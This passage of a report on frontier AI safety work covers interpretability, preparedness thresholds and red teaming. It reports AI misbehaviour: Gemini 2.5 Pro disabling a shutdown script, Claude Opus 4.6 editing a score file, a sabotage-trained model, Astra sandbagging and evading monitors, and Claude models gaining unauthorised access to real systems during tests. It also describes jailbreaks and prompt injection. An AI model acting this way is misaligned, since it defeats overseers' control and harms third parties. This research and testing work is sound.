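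They expected a detector built on a few clean features to pick up the essentials and ignore incidental wording. They thought an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation, was more likely to be misled. The probe was nearly perfect, including on the new jailbreaks. A detector using one feature could not fit the training examples. One using about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

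Smith and colleagues allow that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder had nothing to find. They also found that a probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activation, which suggests that the reconstruction loses relevant information. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results with steering models and removing knowledge from them. The autoencoder's features did help to spot flaws in the data, such as formatting that differed between the harmful and harmless examples.

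At the end of 2025 the team announced a broader change, which its leader, Neel Nanda, also presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal, partly because results had been disappointing. Autoencoders still left large errors, and networks often compensate when a researcher disables one part, which makes the result of an intervention hard to interpret. Models had also changed and now work through long tasks with software tools. Existing techniques are poor at analysing this work, but the models also show behaviour worth studying directly, such as reward hacking and test awareness.

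The team now starts from a safety problem and picks a measurable task as a proxy for it. Researchers first try the methods that take the least effort, including reading the model's chain of thought. Exploratory work has a fixed time limit, ideally two weeks, after which researchers should show that their insight predicts or improves something.

In one investigation, this approach led researchers far from interpretability in the usual sense, because they did not need to examine the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been disabling a shutdown script while it worked on math problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and found two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt so that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

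Google DeepMind concedes that a two-week limit might favour quick results over breakthroughs, and members of the team disagree about how much open-ended work to keep. The team argues that curiosity already attracts plenty of researchers to basic questions, so the next researcher will probably do more good on a practical one. That is a reasonable way to assign one more person, but it is little help in deciding how much basic research the field as a whole needs. The team does not claim that such research should stop.

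### The global workspace paper

An ambitious recent study from Anthropic can reasonably be called both a safety project and basic science. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model has something that does the same job as the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run unconsciously and mostly separately. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read.

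They looked for patterns that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to an activation at one layer alters the final layer, at the current token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to remove what was peculiar to any one of them. The result for each layer is a table of numbers, J, which they apply to a new activation:

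word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × activation))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning its final activation into words, and "softmax" converts the result into probabilities. Sorting the scores gives a readable list of words. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the space these patterns describe.

The J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the network's internal activity, but much of Claude's reasoning depends on it. Researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space and asked about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude gave the Chinese answer to all four, so the four lookups must have used the same stored concept. When the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning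 dropped to almost nothing.

All this is recognisably science, and Anthropic treated it that way by publishing code and inviting comments from outside experts. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces these experts. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), helped develop the workspace theory. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing during their exchanges with Lindsey, partly in response to their queries. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything, and list differences between Claude and the brain, such as the lack of feedback loops within a single pass through the network.

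The lens is also an auditing tool. In one case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. When Anthropic applied the lens to this case, "manipulation" ranked high while the model typed the false values. Another test used a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. Its J-space contained "secretly" and "fraud" even at the start of coding answers that looked ordinary, while the J-space of an unmodified model did not. The lens also picked out "reward" and "bias" in a model with the same kind of planted aim as the one in the 2025 exercise.

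These examples are promising, but they don't yet show that the lens can reliably detect misbehavior. The researchers already knew what was wrong in each case, and somebody has to interpret the words. For example, "realistic" appeared as Opus decided to edit the file. Anthropic thinks this probably means the model intended the false data to look plausible, but other readings are possible. A developer would also need to know how often such words appear during honest work. The basic lens only captures concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

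The theory also produced a training method. If a model reasons with patterns for things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations without interruptions, and removing the new patterns largely undid the improvement. This supports open-ended research, since a question about the brain led to a way of shaping a model's behaviour.

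On this evidence, the labels "safety function" and "basic science" fit individual projects better than whole teams. Swapping France for China answered a question about how models work, while subtracting test awareness from Sonnet 4.5 was safety work because Anthropic needed a more trustworthy figure for a model it was about to release. A useful test is whether anyone's decision about a model depends on the result. Much interpretability research would fail that test today, though its defenders can fairly reply that future audits will need the tools it develops.

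### Where the teams sit

In January 2026 Anthropic listed its interpretability jobs under the broad category AI Research & Engineering. The team often works with Alignment Science and Societal Impacts on making models safer, and with Pretraining on a project about model architectures. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* says that engineers on the team also build tools that let other groups use its findings. According to a copy of a newer Anthropic advertisement, carried by another website in June 2026, the work now also feeds into safety audits "with real deadlines".

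A release date limits how long those audits can take, while a project like the workspace study can run until the researchers have an explanation. Lindsey's group usually starts with odd behaviour, explores it freely, and then tests its insights on a practical task. Its publications tend to be long papers with interactive displays. Being placed in research makes this way of working easier, although the group's success may matter as much. Google DeepMind's researchers advise most people to accept stricter limits, but they think the group's record justifies looser ones.

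At Google DeepMind, interpretability still belongs to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. As of July 2026, its interpretability researchers worked on production defences for Gemini, built agents that show alignment colleagues how a new training technique has changed a model, and investigated whether suspicious behaviour had a malign cause. They also release tools for outside researchers and publish negative results as informal posts. But Shah and Farquhar say most of their team's contribution to developing safeguards remains unpublished.

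An earlier hiring post from Google DeepMind already listed interpretability under the same safety team, so a reorganization did not cause the group's change of direction. The group changed its research questions after its experiments produced disappointing results.

In a June 2026 job advertisement, OpenAI listed its interpretability team under Safety Systems but described the research as curiosity-driven and asked staff to publish. It also asked them to steer projects towards "demonstrable usefulness and/or long-term scalability", which allows for both safety work and basic science. Mowshowitz reports that the company has since agreed to host interpretability researchers from the firm Goodfire.

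A heading on a careers page is weak evidence about power inside a company, and the next reorganisation may make the heading out of date. OpenAI mentions collaboration across teams in its advertisement but doesn't name the teams. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states in these advertisements which executive the interpretability team reports to, or whether its findings can hold back a release.

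## How do preparedness teams judge whether a model is dangerous?

Unlike most interpretability researchers, preparedness staff can usually say in advance what a worrying result would lead to, because their company's frontier safety policy sets out what follows when a model reaches a capability threshold. Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold is harder, because nobody can test this directly by giving the model to a would-be attacker and waiting to see what happens.

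### From a threat to a finding

Staff begin with a threat model, an account of how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be something nobody could cause in the same way, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI. And it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

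OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these conditions, and now handles it through its Model Spec and its rules for users. Nuclear weapons are on a secondary list, partly because a company cannot fully study them without classified information.

The team then turns the threat model into a threshold, a statement about the model's abilities that tests can support or undermine. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat or, when connected to the right equipment, complete the whole process without human help.

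Preparedness teams then test the model. If it refuses every question about weapons, testers can't tell what information it could provide, and a user with a good jailbreak might get that information anyway. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should also try retraining the model, since outsiders could do the same.

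Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment. OpenAI's biology tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. If the results leave doubt, the team can do a deep dive, which may involve expert red-teaming, outside assessors or laboratory studies. Another method is the uplift trial, in which testers compare how novices perform with and without the model. METR reports that Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

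To compare the results with the threshold, OpenAI chooses a score on each automated test in advance that would suggest the model has reached it. It wants these tests to have high recall and high precision:

recall = dangerous models flagged ÷ all dangerous models

precision = dangerous models flagged ÷ all models flagged

A test can miss dangerous models (low recall) or flag harmless ones, which then get safeguards they don't need (low precision). Few models have crossed a threshold, so a company has little data for estimating recall or precision. Partly for that reason, the final judgement takes into account expert opinion and how far people trust the test, as well as the score.

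If the model is over the threshold, staff list the ways the harm could still happen, match safeguards to each, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work. If the concern is a malicious user, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the concern is a misaligned model, OpenAI might argue that the model cannot carry out the harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that the surrounding system gives it no means to act.

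Staff put all this into two documents, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, which go to the Safety Advisory Group. The Safeguards Report must state how much risk remains and any notable limits of the evidence.

### Why a test can miss what a model can do

OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. Testers have weeks, while users have as long as the model is on sale, and someone may invent a better scaffold in the meantime. Users can also keep trying. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then over n attempts:

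chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time looks unimpressive in a test with one attempt per task, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. This matters most when failed attempts have little consequence, as is often true for someone probing software on their own computer.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. Any low score from Astra is therefore weaker evidence of limited ability, because the monitors might have missed sandbagging. But these were adversarial tests, and they don't show that Astra held back in its real assessments. OpenAI's rule is to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

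Companies therefore leave a margin. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds meant to give warning if a model could reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer of this kind but dropped it in 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

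A company can also treat a model as if it had crossed the threshold without first establishing whether it has. Proving that a model lacks an ability may take longer than adding the safeguards, and a mistake on the side of caution does less harm. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. Anthropic did something similar for sabotage by its own models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, to avoid relying solely on threshold assessments.

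### Three policies compared

OpenAI applied the cyber threshold from its April 2025 framework to Astra in September 2026. The Anthropic policy in the table dates from July 2026, and the Google DeepMind policy dates from April 2026.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
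| Levels | High and Critical | Two for weapons, one for each other risk | Critical levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
| Who tests | Staff and domain experts; outsiders when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Internal specialists; outsiders as appropriate | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who decides | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
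| What the policy promises to disclose | Test results and the reasons for releasing major models | A Risk Report every three to six months, and separate analyses of significantly more capable models | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks; wider disclosure is optional |

Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyber operations, although METR's 2025 comparison listed them among the risks in its earlier policy. A model as good at hacking as Astra would not cross an Anthropic threshold for that reason alone, but the company can discuss the danger in a Risk Report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which its Preparedness Framework does not track.

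Anthropic also changed the commitments in its policy. Earlier versions promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In April, it added that it might also pause in other circumstances.

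The other two companies also decide what is safe enough partly by how their rivals behave. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but it must say so publicly, stay more protective than that developer and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's assessors can count a risk as smaller if equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public.

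The companies try to keep their thresholds from drifting by using fixed baselines. If testers compared each new model with the AI already on sale, every release would look like a small step and none might ever cross a threshold. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold in biology. Google DeepMind compares misuse with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its higher weapons threshold.

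Automated AI research is harder to define. Anthropic sets its threshold at either a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year makes training effectively 9 times larger, so a doubled year would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times larger.

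In July 2026 the company clarified that AI could speed up research a great deal without crossing this threshold, if other factors slowed progress by as much. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway improvement, but it also means a model could be doing much of a company's research before this second route applied. Google DeepMind has a separate level for full automation of any research team working on AI capabilities, and OpenAI's Critical level includes a sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024.

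### How OpenAI judged Astra

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had classified several models as High for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Sol. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests on Astra and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's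 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the program much more often than Sol did, and wrote far less text while doing so. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

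Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that began when someone opened a web file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical.

The expert work supports this finding better than the benchmarks do, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. Even so, OpenAI relied on judgement to extend the finding from the systems it described to "many" systems and "all severity levels". That judgement was probably correct, since a model that can break a modern browser without guidance can probably break other systems too. Waiting for proof on each system would also have delayed the safeguards.

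OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In practice, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It set out what safeguards for a model like Astra had to cover in the same post that announced the finding. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply before that post. But the rule is weaker than it looks if a company can keep training while it decides whether a model is Critical.

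OpenAI then had to show that the safeguards were sufficient. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra's refusals still failed roughly one time in twelve, which would not stop a determined attacker, so the company also relies on classifiers and account monitoring. To assess the danger from the model itself, testers added decoy targets to the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face. Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of simulations in which it had been told to develop exploits, while Astra never did.

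OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a public version that is limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocks the writing of exploits. The Critical label therefore describes what the model can do with the right access, which is considerably more than ordinary customers get. Monitors can also interrupt customers' tasks. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review a paused task and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

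Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so a later model that hacks much better than Astra would get the same label. Under the European Union's code of practice, which METR quotes, companies should define, for each risk, at least one level that the model has not reached. OpenAI could define such a level using the separate risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework.

### One threshold reached and the next not

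Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one.

A model meets the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and lacks only one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could take such a project from design to use. A model meets the higher threshold if it can substitute for that specialist.

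The two thresholds therefore measure different kinds of help. A novice lacks ordinary competence, which a good tutor can supply. The well-funded team already has that competence and needs rare expertise, much of it unwritten. A model could be an excellent tutor but a poor substitute for a specialist, so the split finding makes sense.

Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher threshold is harder to defend than OpenAI's finding on Astra. OpenAI needed only convincing demonstrations of what Astra could do. Anthropic had to argue that a patient, well-funded team would also fail to get Opus 5.5 to do what it had failed to do in Anthropic's own tests, and tests show only the least a model can do. Anthropic also rewrote this threshold in May 2026 to fit the danger it had in mind more closely.

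For a model at the lower threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic used to define future ASLs with lists of required controls, but it now uses the term only for protections already in place. For a model at the higher threshold, it would extend protections at least this strong to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them early.

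### The specialists

OpenAI had domain experts write its biology tests, and Anthropic's internal subject-matter experts carry out its assessments and draft its Risk Reports. Someone who has worked in a laboratory knows which steps beginners fail at and which only look difficult on paper. A security researcher can tell whether a program has merely crashed or is under an attacker's control, and can check whether a flaw is really new. Machine-learning engineers build the scaffolds and the versions of the model that don't refuse, because otherwise the biologists and security researchers would be testing a weaker model than the one an attacker might use.

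Preparedness staff (it is unclear whether OpenAI's still form one team) also need outside help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask specialists who know little about AI for a second opinion, and the company has to consult the US government on nuclear risks.

For automated AI research, the best evidence may come from the company's ordinary researchers. Google DeepMind tests conservatively for misuse because it assumes that attackers may try harder than its testers to get dangerous help out of a model. It doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than Google to speed up AI research, so it can partly judge whether a model has reached the threshold for automated AI research by how much its own work has accelerated.

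### Marking their own homework

The obvious objection is that each company chooses the threats, writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the safeguards for a model it then sells, and can also change the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the new Risk Reports but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company's update was an improvement but had a thin section on governance and little external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework doesn't commit the company to much.

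These criticisms are fair, but self-assessment does not always favour the developer. OpenAI delayed its flagship model because of tests it had designed and run itself. The bigger worry is close calls, where a commercial deadline could influence a judgement that outsiders cannot check.

The companies' best reply is that outsiders test the models too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's evaluations since November 2023 in areas that matter to national security and public safety. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. An outside team can repeat a company's tests, try methods its staff overlooked and report a different result.

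Companies still largely decide how much outside testing and review takes place. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. A separate check, about once a year, covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

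Outside testing is a good way to address the suspicion that a company has misread its results or made them look better than they are, but it does little to address the complaint that the company set the threshold in the wrong place, because outside testers can't move it. Anthropic concedes much of this in its policy, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

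## What do internal red teams do that other testers do not?

Red teamers look for failures that nobody has thought to write a test for. Preparedness staff, by contrast, decide in advance which ability worries them and what score would count as a warning. A standard safety evaluation is also planned in advance, and might give a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. A red team might ask whether a criminal could connect the model to speech software and have it run phone scams. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that Microsoft's AI Red Team built to find out.

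Developers need both benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark makes it easy to compare many models on the same questions, but it covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes much more human effort, and its results are hard to compare. Once a red team has found a new kind of failure, other staff can write a benchmark for it. At Microsoft, separate teams run the standard safety benchmarks.

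### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to this game and to American Cold War exercises in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Both were meant to test a plan against someone who wanted it to fail. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military also trained officers to challenge their own side's assumptions, because analysts who all agree can miss a threat.

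In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. A modern security red team imitates a real attacker, and may trick an employee or get into a building as well as hack a server. The system's defenders are called the blue team.

AI red teams adopted the attacker's point of view but count more kinds of behavior as failures. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who mean no harm. In one test, it asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without mentioning their gender, and counted the men and women in the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user gets it than when someone deliberately provokes it.

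### From scope to repair

The team first decides what to look for. Microsoft's red teamers start with the possible damage and work backwards to how it might happen. With an email summariser, for example, a user might click a fraudulent link because it appeared in a summary. A scammer would cause this by exploiting models' difficulty in telling their user's instructions from instructions hidden in a message. The team also considers what the model can do and where people will use it. A small model that knows little biology may not need testing for bioweapons risks, and a mistake does more harm in a summary of patient records than in a short story.

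The testers and the product's owners then agree on rules of engagement. In computer security, these rules set out which systems the testers may attack, what kind of attacker they should imitate, what they must not do, and who will tell outsiders about a flaw and when. The rules can also give the testers legal protection, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025).

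When the attacker is an AI agent, written limits are not enough, and the test environment itself has to keep the model within the agreed scope. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records of cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, it reported three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

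People and software share the testing. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT produces variations of a prompt, sends them to the model and scores the answers. Software can recognise hate speech well enough, but it is less reliable on medicine or weapons, so the team asks specialists to judge those answers. Testers also repeat each attempt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. One bad answer proves that a failure is possible, but a clean run proves much less. If 50 independent attempts all go well, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level comes from

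(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 5.8%

The model could still fail about one time in seventeen, so a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the product is safe.

The team's report explains how to reproduce each failure and what damage it could do. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, which the product teams then have to fix. In one operation, the red team found that an outdated component in an AI video service might have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal resources. The product's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

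Problems in the model itself are rarely so easy to repair. Engineers can train a model to resist one attack and find that a variation still works. For its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft alternated rounds of attack and repair, checking each time whether the latest fix had caused new problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect this work ever to be complete. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

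### Three jobs with the same name

Some red teams attack products and the infrastructure around them. Microsoft set up its team in 2018, at first to find ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning systems. Between 2021 and October 2024, it tested over 100 generative AI products, including bare models and complete applications, in more than 80 operations. Google introduced a similar team in 2023, which works closely with the company's existing security red team. These teams examine the whole product because two applications built on the same model can have different weaknesses, such as in their databases or input filters.

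OpenAI mostly uses the term for probing a model's behaviour before release. Testers try to get forbidden answers out of the model and look for problems such as bias and bad advice. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the company recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and used their findings to improve the model. Microsoft's team does this kind of work too. It has tested how chatbots respond to users who are grieving or talk about harming themselves, and is developing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology and medicine.

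Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies model abilities that matter to national security. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) justified this work on the grounds that models might eventually acquire such abilities. By March 2025, the team had found that models were approaching, and sometimes exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and expert-level knowledge in parts of biology. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the models did not yet substantially raise national security risks.

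Much of the work of Anthropic's red team is what OpenAI would call preparedness. The team also studies how models behave when they act on their own. In one experiment, described on its research blog, the team let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month.

Some of the Frontier Red Team's recent work is closer to a blue team's. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* web page listed prototyping defences as part of the team's mission. The team offers to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software whose maintainers sign up, and it has used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries. Logan Graham, who has led the team since November 2022, gave Congress a biography that describes the job as "evaluating and enhancing" the advanced capabilities of AI models (Graham, 2025). A traditional red team would not normally be responsible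 for enhancing what it tests.

### Where Anthropic's team sits

Some accounts place the Frontier Red Team on the policy side of Anthropic, which is plausible for 2025. Anthropic published the team's March 2025 findings under the heading "Policy", and Fortune (2025) pictured Graham with Jack Clark, the co-founder who was then head of policy. Neither detail proves that the team reported to Clark.

The Frontier Red Team's place within Anthropic became clearer on 11 March 2026, when the company announced the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of powerful AI and shares what it learns with the public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) lists the red team as one of three existing teams that moved into the Institute, along with Societal Impacts and Economic Research. Clark leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Anthropic made Public Policy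 a separate organisation under Sarah Heck, so the red team is not on the policy side now, and it is unclear whether it ever formally was.

Graham still led the team in July 2026, when *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reported on Graham's appeal for common rules. The team's web page did not name a parent unit in late November, so the March announcement remains the best evidence that the team belongs to the Institute.

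Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, points out that a red team's place on the organisation chart shapes its incentives (IGP's *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025)). A team inside a product group will feel pressure not to delay a launch. The Frontier Red Team probably feels less of this pressure, but it has a reason to favour striking findings because its job is to publicise its results widely as well as evaluate models. Fortune called this combination unique among AI companies and noted that it also helps Anthropic's reputation for safety.

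### Is AI red teaming too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming at AI companies still involves attacking systems but no longer involves critical thinking. Most red teams receive a finished model and try to make it misbehave, when they could have questioned the project from the start. They propose red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. Later it would examine the data, how people might rely on the system too much, and whether anyone would notice if its performance slowly declined. Lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the system's field would work alongside the engineers.

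This would make red teaming more useful but harder to distinguish from general risk management. A company that asks its red team to question everything may get fewer of the determined attacks that other staff are not trained to carry out.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of security red teaming. They rely partly on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a stage for agreeing on a test's scope and rules beforehand, which the security field did well, and none of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. However, published papers are weak evidence of what happens inside companies, and Microsoft's team already attacks whole systems.

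The argument about accountability is stronger. In security, testers and the company they test have duties to each other. The company sets goals, protects people who test in good faith, and lets them publish after a grace period. The testers stay within bounds and report what they find through agreed channels. AI developers often lack such arrangements, so a flaw that one developer fixes can remain in another's models. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

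People who disagree say that AI differs too much from ordinary software, and that rules from computer security could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They would prefer separate centres for reporting AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. That is convincing for products like the email assistant, but less so for the Frontier Red Team's work, since a model's knowledge of biology is not a bug that a supplier can patch. Even there, agreed rules on what testers may do and whom they must tell would be useful.

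### What red teamers say about their employers

Good rules do little if managers don't want to hear the results. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. The researchers recruited them through social networks and then through participants' contacts. Five were university researchers and two worked for outsourcing firms. The rest included company red teamers, engineers who did the work alongside other duties, a product manager and a crisis-management expert. The researchers used two early interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. They then coded the transcripts by theme.

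Eleven participants said red teaming began only after the software was built, and four mentioned testing just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework. One red teamer's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another red teamer said furious managers ordered the team to stop after it broke into a weather-prediction system. At a social media company, testers checked only whether a bot would use words on a banned list. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

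The teams were often small and junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Working closely with the developers could also make red teamers predictable. One participant said people who know how a model was trained let that knowledge guide their search for bugs. In the participant's view, this makes them less creative and leads them to attack where the developers have already built defences. Most participants got no formal psychological support for the disturbing material they saw, and at one company managers gradually moved the work on pornographic images to women.

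These accounts show how an organisation can weaken a red team without abolishing it, but not how common this is, especially at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The sample was small, more than half the participants had less than a year's experience, and the two who described the most direct pressure to stop or lose both worked for outsourcing firms. A contractor whose client dislikes the results may be in a weaker position than an employee.

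### Is it for show?

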